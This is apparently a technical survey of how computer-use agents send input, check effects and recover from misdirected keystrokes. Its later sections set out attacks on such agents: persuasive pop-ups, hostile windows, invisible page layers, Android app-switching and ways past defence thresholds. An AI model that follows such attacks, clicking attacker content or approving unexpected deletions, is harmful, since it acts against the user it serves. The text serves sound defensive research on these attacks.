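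Foreground input works with more programs because it resembles what a person does. Games and canvas programs that ignore posted events usually respond to it, and so do right-click menus on web pages. Hybrid Computer Use, the interface with the layout and target guards described earlier, prioritizes completing the action and uses accessibility operations or focused input as needed. Cua Driver, by contrast, avoids disturbing the desktop when it can.

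Wang and colleagues, who developed Hybrid Computer Use, compared the two interfaces:

| Benchmark | Model | Hybrid Computer Use | Cua Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | GPT-6 Astra | 72.37% | 68.82% |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks fully completed | GPT-6 Astra | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| Windows Agent Arena | GPT-5.4 | 80.86% | 71.89% |
| MacAgentBench, 28 selected tasks | GPT-5.4 | 25 completed | 24 completed |

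Hybrid Computer Use scored higher in every row, though some of the margins are small. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, so the difference in full completions is one task. On Windows Agent Arena, a set of 111 Windows tasks, Cua Driver scored zero on one task because it made the spreadsheet program freeze and run out of memory. On the other 110, Hybrid Computer Use did better on 14, Cua Driver on 6, and they tied on 90. If neither had an advantage, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

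The scores can't show whether foreground input is better than background input. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues enabled foreground input for every call on both interfaces, so Cua Driver could also bring windows forward. They don't say whether they used the same setting on Windows Agent Arena.

Other differences between the interfaces, including how they batch actions and report results, may explain much of the gap. On OSWorld 2.0, Hybrid Computer Use averaged 78.4 tool calls per task, compared with 111.7 for Cua Driver. In a separate test on the original OSWorld with GPT-5.4, Wang and colleagues removed Hybrid Computer Use's screenshot and mouse tools, and it still scored 3.79 points higher than Cua Driver.

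The main experiments also ran on isolated Linux desktops, where there was no user to disturb. Agents lost no points for moving the pointer or covering someone's work, so Cua Driver got no credit for avoiding this. A fair test would run the same interface in both modes while a script types in another application, and would count completed tasks, misdirected inputs and any of the script's keystrokes that failed to reach that application.

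On a dedicated virtual machine, a builder can use foreground input freely as long as the harness checks the destination first. On a person's own computer, it makes sense to try code or accessibility actions first and use foreground input only for programs that accept nothing else. Each switch to the foreground again risks sending the agent's input to the person's window or the person's typing to the agent's, so the harness should wait for a pause in typing, run the pre-input check, send a single action and return focus to the person's window.

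## Confirming the effect, keeping track and recovering

Input can miss its target whether the harness sends it in the foreground or the background, so an agent needs to check what each action did before planning the next. A report of "success" can mean that the harness sent the input, that the intended control received it, or that the intended change happened.

Suppose an agent types a delivery date into a web form. The operating system may accept the keystrokes from the harness but pass them to a chat window, so the date field never receives them. Or the field may receive the date and the form may reject it because it falls on a Sunday. The result can also look right by accident. If a checkbox was already ticked, an agent whose click landed elsewhere will find it ticked and may conclude that the click worked. The harness therefore needs to record the control's state before the action as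 well as after it.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The harness sent the input | The operating system accepted the call | Another window may have received it |
| The intended control received it | The control had focus just before and just after the keystroke, or its value changed | The application may have rejected or altered the input |
| The intended change happened | The agent reads the value back, reloads the page or opens the saved file | The action may have changed something else as well |

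The right check depends on what the agent was trying to change. In their instructions to agents, Wang and colleagues write that "Accepted input is not evidence." They tell agents to read a saved file from disk, read an exact value back from the application, take a full-size screenshot to judge appearance, and reload a web page to see whether a change has persisted. Reloading also helps with the web content described earlier that can return a value it never applied.

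*VeriCUA* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' work, separates three sources of evidence. The trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did, the surface is what the live interface shows now, and the persisted state is what files, databases and stored settings contain. These sources can conflict. In an earlier example, the agent typed "3" at a greyed-out box and clicked OK. Its trajectory contained a plausible series of inputs, but the surface still showed "10" in the box.

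### Feedback returned with each action

Wang and colleagues' Hybrid Computer Use interface returns a short report after each batch of accessibility actions. An "effect" line lists what changed in each target, and a "windows" line lists any windows that opened, closed or took focus. In the example given to agents, the effect line shows that a checkbox named "Interface" went from unticked to ticked, and the windows line shows that a dialog named "Insert Sheet" opened and took focus. The report also lists other changes in the accessibility tree since the last version the model received. If the report contains the information the agent needs, the agent doesn't need another observation.

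The windows line is the most useful part for an agent that may have lost focus. If an agent presses a key in a spreadsheet and the report lists a software updater as newly focused, the agent can deal with the updater before it types anything else. However, the windows line, like the window list, would miss a layer inside a web page and could miss a GNOME notification banner.

The effect line can instead read "no visible change", meaning the interface checked the target for a difference and found none, or "unknown", meaning it couldn't determine the effect, in which case it also gives the reason. These call for different responses. If an agent clicks "Place order" and the effect is unknown, a second click could duplicate the order. Wang and colleagues therefore instruct the agent to inspect the application before any retry. If the interface reports that it sent nothing, the agent can try again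 after fixing the cause.

A recorded run shows why the claims need separate evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol typed a vaccine's name into a search field on a booking site. The report on this action showed the new text in the field but warned that the interface had not verified delivery to the intended target. The text was better evidence than the delivery status. The agent then searched the accessibility tree for the vaccine's name, found it in both the search field and another element, and clicked the other element, which opened a page titled "Book Appointment".

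openJiuwen returns an image instead of a list of changes. As Yu and colleagues explain in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, the harness marks each desktop action as a success or a failure. For an input, success means only that the harness delivered it at the stated position in the stated window. The harness then waits 0.8 seconds, captures that window and adds the image to the reply, so the model can judge the effect on its next turn.

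The delay is long enough for the 300-millisecond panel animation described earlier, but not for every dialog. The image shows only the window the agent named, so if a chat program opens a reply box elsewhere on the screen, the image may not show it, even if the box now has the keyboard focus. Launching a window, raising a window or moving the pointer returns text without an image. A builder can cover these gaps by adding a list of newly opened and newly focused windows to every reply the agent receives.

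### Comparing the result with an expectation

The result of an action is easier to judge if the agent has already stated what should happen. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) describes VeriGUI, an agent that produces its reasoning, a verdict on the previous action, the next action and its expected effect. For a click on "Save As", a useful expectation would be that a dialog with that name opens and its file name field takes the focus. The agent can check this on the next screen, and it covers where the next keystroke will go. If the agent instead expected the file to be saved, it could only check that several steps later.

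Software can also mark what changed on screen after an action. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a method that draws numbered red boxes around the changed regions in the before and after screenshots. One model call describes the changes, and a second uses that description and both images to decide whether the action succeeded. The second call's prompt instructs the model to treat the description as "absolute ground truth", so an error in the description can carry over into the verdict. If the description mentions new text in a message box but omits which application the box belongs to, misdirected typing could pass as a success. Some changes, such as a clock update or an incoming notification, may also have nothing to do with the action.

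*EchoPath* uses four verdicts rather than a plain yes or no: succeeded, progressed, pending and blocked. "Progressed" covers a step that has visibly moved towards its goal, such as a download dialog opening, and "pending" covers an operation that still appears to be settling. If the wrong window prevents the next safe step, the verdict is "blocked". An agent that had to choose between success and failure might click again while a slow dialog was loading, and the second click could land on a button in the dialog.

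These methods assume that a model can predict, or at least recognise, where the focus will be after an action. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) offers some evidence on prediction. It introduces models that simulate a computer in text. Given a session's history and the next mouse or keyboard action, the model predicts the resulting accessibility tree and window state. A judge model, GPT-5.2, compares each prediction with what happened on the real desktop.

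The judge's instructions amount to a list of what an agent should keep track of on a desktop:

- the active application, the focused window, its title and the stacking order;
- any open dialogs and menus, and whether they block interaction;
- the focused input, the cursor position and the selected text or items;
- the exact names of visible files, tabs and terminals.

The judge scores five qualities from 1 to 5. A prediction with the wrong focus should score 1 or 2 for consistency, and one with the wrong main window should score 1 or 2 for factual accuracy. Before giving a 4 or 5, the judge must verify details including the active window and the focused control. It must also penalise a prediction in which the focus moves or a dialog closes when the latest action gives no reason for it. Agents make the same mistake when they assume that a pop-up has closed or that they have successfully switched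 applications.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest desktop score, 70.20 out of 100. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 67.89, compared with 60.85 for the model it started from, so training on prediction helped. The scores rate the whole predicted desktop, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives no separate figure for focus.

A separate set of tests, more relevant to tracking, uses short programs to check whether a prediction is consistent with something that happened earlier in the session. The best desktop result was 60.9%, compared with 85.2% for web pages and 83.9% for Android phones. These models are no longer current, and an agent that can look at a real screen doesn't have to predict everything on it. Even so, the gap is a reason to have the harness record the desktop's state instead of relying on the model to remember it.

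### What automatic checks save

Yu and colleagues tested how much checking helps by removing three features from openJiuwen: the capture after each input, the wait for the target window to become active (with the failure report if it doesn't), and the success or failure mark. They ran the reduced harness on 23 tasks in LibreOffice Writer and 26 in GIMP. It scored 47 out of 49 points, while the full harness had scored 49.

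Neither lost point came from a missing check. In Writer, the task was to convert uppercase text to lowercase. The agent changed only the passages written entirely in capitals, but the reference answer had no capitals. In GIMP, the agent flipped an image and saved it correctly, but the benchmark's export script then failed to produce a file. This task had also failed in an earlier run of the full harness.

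The larger effect was on how the agent worked, as the GIMP results show:

| 26 GIMP tasks | With the checks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, keystrokes and other interface actions | 201 | 226 |
| Requests to see the screen | 61 | 195 |
| Model calls | 331 | 513 |
| Time per task | 210 seconds | 206 seconds |

Without automatic captures, the agent requested them itself. Each request took a separate model call, and the estimated cost rose by 57%. In Writer, requests to see the screen also rose, from 37 to 196, but this comparison is less reliable because the full run used an earlier version of the harness.

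So the experiment compared two ways of getting the same checks. It didn't test an agent that carries on without checking the screen, like the one that pasted data back into Excel. The harness also still raised the target window, which would have prevented many errors that a later check might catch. If an agent already checks the screen often, returning a capture with every action can save its builder money. A weaker agent that rarely asks to see the screen might also become more accurate, but Yu and colleagues tested only Claude Opus 5.

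### Keeping track of several windows

Checking one action at a time isn't enough when a task moves between applications. An agent that copies figures from Excel into Word has to remember where the figures came from, where they should go and how far it has got, even if an update reminder appears halfway through. The harness can keep this in a short record:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | Excel window w3, cells B2 to B9 |
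| Destination | Word window w5, empty line under "Revenue" |
| Field to return to | The same line in w5, focused before the update reminder opened |
| Last confirmed step | Copied eight figures; clipboard contents match |
| Next step | Paste |

The record includes window references because titles can change when a document is saved or a browser loads a page. The harness can automatically record which field to return to by saving the control that had focus whenever a new window takes focus. When that window closes, the harness compares the current focus with the saved field. If they differ, it selects the saved field again before the agent types, or reports the difference if the field no longer exists.

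The wait steps in Hybrid Computer Use also affect where keystrokes go. When an agent waits for a named window, its next keystrokes go to that window. The agent can instead wait for the interface to change and then settle, but its keystrokes then go to whichever window has focus, which could be unrelated. An agent that knows the name of the dialog it expects should wait for it by name.

A record is useful only if the model reads it. Before each model call, openJiuwen adds a copy of its task notes to the end of the input, and it removes the copy afterwards so that copies don't build up. The window record could go in the same place. openJiuwen also counts things that don't appear on the screen. After six edits in one window without a save shortcut, it reminds the agent to save. If the same desktop call fails in the same way three times, it advises the agent to change its approach, and after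 six failures it blocks the next identical call.

That last counter would probably miss an agent that keeps clicking a control behind a dialog. The harness marks each click as a success because it delivered the click to the right window, even though the click had no effect. To catch this, a builder could also count how many actions in a row left the target window unchanged.

Keeping track also involves discarding old information. After screen input that might have changed the desktop, Hybrid Computer Use stops relying on its last reading of the accessibility tree and requires a new one. Old screenshots are harder to manage, because an image of Excel from five steps ago may be the only record of a figure the agent needs, or it may show a window that has since closed. openJiuwen keeps the last three screenshots and replaces older ones with a note that the image is gone and the screen may have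 changed since.

Yu and colleagues chose three so that an agent working in two windows would still have a recent image of each. They tested the choice on OSWorld-Verified's 93 multi-application tasks:

| Screenshots kept | Other tracking features | Score out of 93 | Loss | Tasks stopped at the 100-action limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | On | 83.19 | – | 2 |
| Latest only | Off | 77.08 | 6.6 percentage points | 7 |
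| All | Off | 78.08 | 5.5 percentage points | 3 |

The setup that kept three screenshots scored higher than both alternatives, which also lacked five other features: the repeated task notes, the count of remaining actions, the reminder to save, the reminder to stop only looking, and the handling of repeated failures. Any of these could account for the difference. Only the comparison between keeping one screenshot and keeping all of them isolates the number of screenshots, and those scores differ by one point. Yu and colleagues regard differences of one or two tasks as normal variation between runs. A run with three screenshots and the other features off would have separated the effect of the screenshots from that of the features.

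Keeping the last three images also doesn't guarantee one from each window. Every successful input to a named window returns a capture, so three successful actions in Word can push out the last view of Excel. A harness could instead keep the latest capture of each window named in the record. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it is closer to the reasoning behind keeping three images.

### Recovering from a misdirected input

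When a check shows that input may have gone to the wrong place, the agent's next action can make things worse. If the agent presses Escape or Ctrl+Z to recover, those keystrokes also go to whatever has the focus. The following procedure limits the damage.

1. **Stop.** The harness cancels the remaining inputs in the batch and releases any key or mouse button it was holding down. The agent may look at the desktop but not change it.
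2. **Identify what received the input.** The harness checks its record of the active window and focused control at the time of each input, and the list of windows that have opened or closed since. If the record is unclear, the agent looks for the missing text in the likely places.
3. **Undo only what is known.** If the agent can see exactly what it added, it removes that and nothing else. It doesn't guess at changes it can't see.
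4. **Restore the focus.** The harness returns to the saved window and field, then confirms both with a new reading.
5. **Resend only the undelivered part.** The agent reads what the intended field already contains and continues from there.

Suppose an agent is typing a 60-character sentence into a document, and the harness checks the focus before each group of 20 characters. A chat window takes the focus partway through the second group. The check before the third group fails, so the harness stops. The document now contains the first 27 characters, the chat box contains the next 13, and the last 20 haven't been sent. The agent deletes the 13 characters from the chat box and leaves anything the user had already written there. It then returns to the end of the text in the document and types only the remaining 33 characters, because resending the whole sentence would duplicate the first 27.

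Some mistakes can't be undone this way. If the agent typed "git push" into the chat and pressed Enter, a colleague may already have read the message. Deleting it would be another action in the user's name, so the agent should tell the user what it sent and let them decide whether to delete it. Undo can also reverse the wrong change. After an accidental paste into a spreadsheet, pressing Ctrl+Z once in that spreadsheet normally restores the old cells, but if the user has edited something since, it removes the user's edit first.

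Identifying the recipient is possible only if the harness recorded enough at the time. *Tactile* makes it a design requirement that developers can see what the agent observed, selected, executed and verified. Hybrid Computer Use also helps with the last step of the procedure. When a batch stops early, its error message gives the number of completed actions and indicates whether the interface sent any input. Wang and colleagues tell the agent to send only what remains and never to repeat a request that the interface has marked as unsafe to retry. After two attempts based on the same idea without new evidence, the agent should try another method rather than nudge the coordinates, add an extra Enter or restart the application in the hope that something works.

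### How well agents return to an earlier state

The best available test of recovery comes from Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*. They measured whether agents could return a computer to the state it was in before a mistake, using tasks from OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena. Their method, ReTRACE, works as follows:

1. An agent completes a task. The researchers replay its actions three times and keep the run only if it succeeds every time.
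2. They replay the run up to a chosen step, which becomes the target state. The same model then deliberately goes off course, usually for one action in the short version of the test and for up to five in the long version.
3. The agent gets a limited number of steps to return to the target state.
4. The researchers replay the rest of the original run. The recovery succeeds only if the task then passes its usual check and the restored screen closely matches the original one.

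The replay is meant to detect differences in hidden settings when two screens look identical. The screen comparison detects cases where the task can still succeed but the interface hasn't returned to its earlier state.

Bang and colleagues first let each agent continue without telling it to recover. They then told it explicitly to return to the target state, which raised the success rate by an average of about 18 percentage points. In a separate experiment on OSWorld, they added recovery to whole tasks. After each step, another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, checked for errors and chose the state to return to, and the agent had ten steps to reach it.

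| Model | Returned without instruction, within 2 steps | Returned without instruction, within 10 steps | Tasks completed, no recovery | Tasks completed, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 54.9% | 51.6% |

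Three of the agents did worse with more steps, probably because an agent with steps to spare fixes the mistake and carries on with the task. It has then moved past the target state, which the test counts as a failure. The low rates therefore show that agents rarely go back on their own, but they don't show that agents rarely fix their mistakes.

The effects on whole tasks are small. Bang and colleagues conclude that accurate recovery helps and that poor recovery can send an agent further off course. The direction of the results fits that conclusion, but each figure averages only two runs, and none of the four changes is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

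The effect of explicit instructions is the most useful result for the procedure above. An agent that isn't told to recover will usually continue without doing so, so a harness that detects a misdirected input should start the recovery itself and specify the window and field to return to.

The details of an error may distract a small model that is trying to recover from it. In three runs with Qwen3.5-9B, the share of tasks completed rose from 39.4% to 44.3% when the recovering agent saw the history only up to the target state, but only to 40.5% when the history also included the mistake. Three runs are too few to settle the matter. The harness can still work out from its own records what received the input and give the agent only the conclusion, for example "13 characters to delete from the chat box, then return to the document".

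Bang and colleagues also describe a run in which nobody checked the restored state. The agent was changing a document's font, and the recovery should have returned it to an open font menu but left a terminal window covering the screen. The agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the menu were still open. The researchers' software had removed the later history and told the agent that the environment was back to normal, which may have encouraged the mistake. This is why the recovery procedure puts a new reading of the window and field before any resent input.

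Unlike real focus errors, the mistakes in ReTRACE were deliberate, and the agents made them on isolated machines where no user was typing and no message reached a colleague. ReTRACE also requires the whole screen to match, while an agent that has typed 13 characters into a chat box only needs to remove them and return to the right field. This is easier, so agents may do better at it than they did in ReTRACE.

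Where the builder controls the machine, restoring a snapshot can replace much of this work. Bang and colleagues took 83 OSWorld tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and recreated an earlier point in each run. Resuming from just before the error succeeded more often than restarting the task, especially when the agent had only one or two further attempts. They recreated those states by replaying actions, but a virtual machine that saves a snapshot before each risky step could achieve the same. A snapshot restores only that machine, so the harness still needs to list anything the agent sent elsewhere after the snapshot, such as an email or an order.

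## When the pop-up or window is hostile

An attacker can choose when and where a dialog opens, whereas an accidental dialog opens at a time and place unrelated to what the agent is doing. The earlier estimate of a 48% chance of a focus change during a task assumed that changes arrive at random. An attacker needs only one dialog, opened in the several seconds before the agent clicks and placed over the button it is about to click. A low rate of accidental errors is therefore weak evidence that an agent can withstand an attack.

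Some hostile pop-ups are already on the screen when the screenshot is taken, and their wording persuades the model to click them. A pre-input check doesn't prevent this, because the pop-up is the target the model chose. Other pop-ups appear after the screenshot, so a sensible click lands on something that wasn't in the image. The model receives no image of the change before the click, so better training doesn't solve this problem.

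### Pop-ups that persuade the model

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) tested agents running on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents clicked a pop-up in 86% of the steps that included one, and their average task success rate fell from about 35% to 18%. Telling an agent to ignore pop-ups, or labelling the pop-ups as advertisements, reduced the click rate by no more than a quarter.

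The test gave the attacker some unusual advantages. Each pop-up contained a summary of the user's request, which a real attacker often wouldn't know. When the pop-ups instead used a guess at the request or a false virus warning, the click rate fell by an average of 61%. Clicking a pop-up also had no effect, and the harness kept showing new ones, so an agent couldn't get rid of them. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which either of two buttons closes the pop-up and only a click on the accepting button counts as a successful attack.

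Later defences have not solved the problem. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built 360 pages with ordinary-looking requests to sign in, pass a security check or grant permission. The attacker could revise each page up to ten times in response to the defence. Attacks reached their final goal, such as a download or text typed into a false sign-in page, about 92% of the time on average across 21 defence set-ups. The harmful destination did not appear in the screenshot, so a defence based only on the image lacked the necessary evidence.

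An attacker can also mislead a model without any persuasive text. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added harmless-looking icons to 885 screenshots from phones, computers and websites. The icons did not cover the correct target or look too much like it. They led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to miss the target on about 22% of the screenshots it had got right without them, compared with 3% for randomly chosen and placed icons. For GUI-Owl-7B, a smaller model trained to operate interfaces, the figures were about 51% and 23%.

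Those percentages overstate how often a single attempt works. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 15 attempts per screenshot and counted a success if any one worked. After the first three attempts, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 7% to 8%. The tests also used still images, so the agent had no chance to notice and correct a wrong click.

A check for changes since the capture would not help, because the icon is already in the capture. Choosing a control by its reference in the accessibility tree might help if the control has a clear name there. Yang and colleagues suggest checking which region the model attends to and whether its sources of information agree, but they tested neither defence.

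### Changes the model never sees

Xu tested three attacks that change the screen after the agent captures it. The attacker's program ran in the same Ubuntu session as the agent, with ordinary user rights, and could not alter the agent or its instructions.

The first attack placed a new window on the screen. A banner in the corner redirected none of Claude Opus 4.6's clicks in 45 trials, because it was far from the target. A warning dialog in the centre also redirected none in 45 trials, though it usually stopped the agent from finishing the task. A window covering the whole screen received the click in 30 of 45 trials.

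In the window swap, a hidden window appeared over the "Place Order" button on a checkout page. In the page change, a transparent layer inside the browser intercepted the click and sent the order form to a different address. The page looked identical before and after. Xu repeated the attacks on two other models:

| Attack, with no defence | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
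| Full-screen window | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Window swap | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Invisible page change | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

The window swap's success rate varied between models because Xu had positioned the window for Claude's usual click point. GPT-4o aimed about 50 pixels lower, so only some of its clicks landed on the window. Qwen3.6-plus clicked 5 to 20 pixels below the window's edge and missed it every time. Its 0% rate is therefore a result of the window's placement, not evidence that the model resists the attack. Xu expects that positioning the window for each model would bring the rate back to nearly 100%, but did not test this.

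Claude's lower figure in the full-screen attack may also have a simple explanation. One of the three tasks was to run a terminal command, which an agent can do by typing. If Claude typed in that task and clicked in the other two, the result would be exactly 30 of 45. Xu doesn't give the results by task, so this is only a guess.

All these results come from a narrow set of situations. Xu describes a benchmark of 50 scenarios, but the published trials cover three tasks per attack, and the window swap and page change used the same checkout page.

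On a desktop, an attacker's program running with the user's rights can often read or delete the user's files without involving an agent. Android isolates applications from one another, so an agent is more useful to an attacker there. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) used an app with no sensitive permissions to bring a different app to the front while an agent was choosing its next tap. The tap then landed in the other app, where it could send a text message or install software.

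This redirected a single tap in every trial, on all six agents tested. Qian and colleagues also tried 15 complete tasks, some of which needed several redirected taps. Two agents carried out all 15, and each of the others carried out at least 10. The agents' reasoning looked normal throughout because they were responding correctly to the screens they had seen. Commercial malware scanners did not flag the attacking app because it contained no code that performed the harmful action.

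Three of their findings affect common safety measures:

- Confirmation dialogs helped only when they seemed out of place. The agents approved an unexpected deletion in 1 of 60 trials, but in 34 of 60 when the previous screen had given them a plausible reason for it. In their introduction, Qian and colleagues describe this as a rise from 0% to 100%, but only one of the six agents reached 100%.
- Agents that noticed they were in the wrong app often went back to the attacker's app to try again, which gave the attacker another opportunity. Three of the five agents measured went back every time.
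- Restricting an agent to certain apps made it return more directly, so it became easier to attack repeatedly.

The recovery procedure described earlier therefore needs a limit. Returning to the original window is sensible after one accidental interruption, but if the same window or page diverts the agent again, the harness should stop and ask the user. Qian and colleagues did not test this or any other defence.

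### Xu's three-layer check

Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one the model used. It also compares the two window lists. Any of three layers can block the click:

| What the layer examines | When it blocks | Readings without an attack | Readings during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch of 160 × 160 pixels around the click | Similarity below 0.92 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.63 for the full-screen window; 0.54 on average for the window swap |
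| The rest of the screen | More than 0.2% of pixels changed | Below 0.04% | 1.1% for the banner; 8.9% for the dialog; 69% for the full-screen window |
| New entries in the window list | A title contains a word such as "alert" or "warning" | No matches | No matches for the window swap |

The patch layer uses the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and gives identical images a score of 1. It detects a different window at the click point but misses a banner elsewhere. The second layer detects the banner by counting pixels whose grey level has changed by more than 20 on a scale from 0 to 255.

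The third layer checks for suspicious titles only in windows that were not on the earlier list. It missed every window swap because the hidden window was already on that list. It would also miss a new window with a harmless-looking title. The window-layout guard in Hybrid Computer Use should avoid both problems.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the first two layers of the check were enough to stop all 135 new-window attack trials and all 45 window swaps. The check stopped only 1 of 45 page changes, and that was a coincidence, because ordinary browser animation had changed 0.4% of the pixels.

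### How far the results go

The figure of 180 overstates how many errors the check prevented. In the 45 banner trials, the agent's click would have reached the right button anyway, so those are false blocks by the definitions used earlier for testing a harness. Without the check, only the full-screen window and the window swap redirected clicks, in 75 of 90 trials. The check is still useful because it stopped all 90 trials of those two attacks, but the banner results measure its sensitivity to any change on the screen.

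Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker. As calculated earlier, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 9.5%. At that rate, an agent would lose nearly six clicks in a 60-click task. The trials also ran on a quiet desktop, where little moved except a clock or a text cursor.

Ordinary activity on a desktop could easily exceed the 0.2% limit. On the 1920 × 1080 screen in these tests, the limit is about 4,100 pixels, or a 64 × 64 square. A video, a scrolling log or a new chat message can change more than that in a few seconds. The harness would then block the click and take a new capture, but the screen would have changed again by the time the model replied, so an agent working beside a video call might never get to click.

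A builder could use the second layer only for actions where a mistake would be serious, or exclude areas known to move. Excluding an area creates a blind spot, but the patch layer still covers the target of a click.

The patch threshold may also have less room for error than it seems. Xu chose 0.92 partly because the first attacks to be measured scored 0.63 or lower. Across all models and tasks, however, the window swap scored as high as 0.89. A hostile window that looked more like the original button could score above 0.92 and pass.

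Typed input is less protected because there is no click coordinate to centre the patch on. Only the other two layers apply, and neither identifies the control that will receive the text. A small window that took keyboard focus could change fewer than 0.2% of the pixels and have an ordinary title. The harness therefore still needs the separate keystroke check described earlier.

### Detecting a hostile page

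The transparent layer left no visible trace, so a defence against it has to examine the page itself. Jiang and colleagues' page monitor, described earlier, cancels an action if it has recorded a change to the page since the capture. They tested it with OpenAI's sample agent on 14 cases, nine on pages they built and five on real websites. Every case led to an error without the monitor, but none did with it in ten runs of each case. Telling the agent in its instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

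The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each action and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click. To find out whether an attacker could use that gap, Jiang and colleagues first worked out the odds in a simplified case. If the agent's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds, and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds, an attacker who picks the best moment succeeds with probability:

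*p* = *w* / (*b* - *a*)

With planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, the predicted success rate is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In practice the attack succeeded less often, 2 times in 1,000 when the page always changed at the same moment and 3 in 1,000 when the moment was random.

Those odds are low for one click, but an attacker who could try at each of 60 actions, with the same chance each time, would succeed at least once in 11% to 16% of tasks. However, many of the failed attempts would change the page before the check and trigger an alert. A harness that stopped after the first few alerts would give the attacker far fewer chances.

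Jiang and colleagues don't measure how often harmless page updates cause the monitor to stop an action. No one appears to have tested the monitor against Xu's transparent layer. The elementFromPoint test described earlier should detect that layer, because it returns the element that would receive the click even if that element is transparent. Neither method is reliable if the attacker controls the browser, for example through a malicious extension.

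Jiang and colleagues propose two features, which browsers currently lack, that would close the remaining gap. One would briefly freeze the part of the page around the target. The other would let an agent attach a condition to a click, such as that the target is still the same button, and the browser would carry out the click only if the condition still held.

### Judging the click as well as the change

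The checks above compare the screen with an earlier state. Another approach is to examine what the agent is about to click and why. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "confused deputy" from computer security, where it means a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. The paper gives three reasons an agent might do this: it misjudges the position of a control, compromised software alters the screenshot before the model receives it, or the screen changes after the capture.

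One defence runs outside the agent. It compares the image at the click point with stored examples of permitted and restricted controls, and compares the agent's stated reasoning with examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions. It blocks the click if either comparison indicates danger. In 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send", the image comparison detected none of the dangerous uses, while the reasoning comparison detected all of them.

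Liu and colleagues tested the defence on 260 screenshots from professional applications, with one correct click and three simulated errors for each. It caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones, for an F1 score of 0.915, a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms. Wrong clicks made up three-quarters of this test but would be much rarer in normal use. If 10 of every 1,000 clicks were wrong, the defence would correctly block about 9 and wrongly block about 111. These false alarms are its main drawback, since it takes only about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre processor.

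The method also can't assess typed text, and someone has to prepare examples for each workplace. If it receives the same altered or outdated screenshot as the model, it may approve the wrong click, so it needs its own fresh capture taken directly from the display. To demonstrate an altered screenshot, the researchers swapped the images of two buttons and sent a click to where they expected a model to aim, without running one. The 56.7% rate of missed clicks they quote for agents comes from a separate benchmark, OSWorld-MCP.

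### Limiting the damage

No single check covers persuasive pop-ups, hostile windows and invisible page changes, so a builder also has to limit the damage from a wrong click. The simplest measure is to give the agent a separate machine or account with only the programs, browser extensions and logins it needs. This makes it harder for a hostile program to get into the agent's session and limits what the agent can do if a web page deceives it.

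Sending background input through the accessibility system can help against hostile windows, because a window drawn over the "Place Order" button does not receive the input. This method doesn't help if the agent has chosen a malicious button or if the page has changed what the correct button does.

For payments, messages and deletions, the harness can ask for the user's approval outside the screen the agent is operating. Just before the action, the harness should read the actual recipient, amount or file from the live application and include it in the request. A request containing only "Click Place Order?" would have looked correct in all of Xu's checkout trials.
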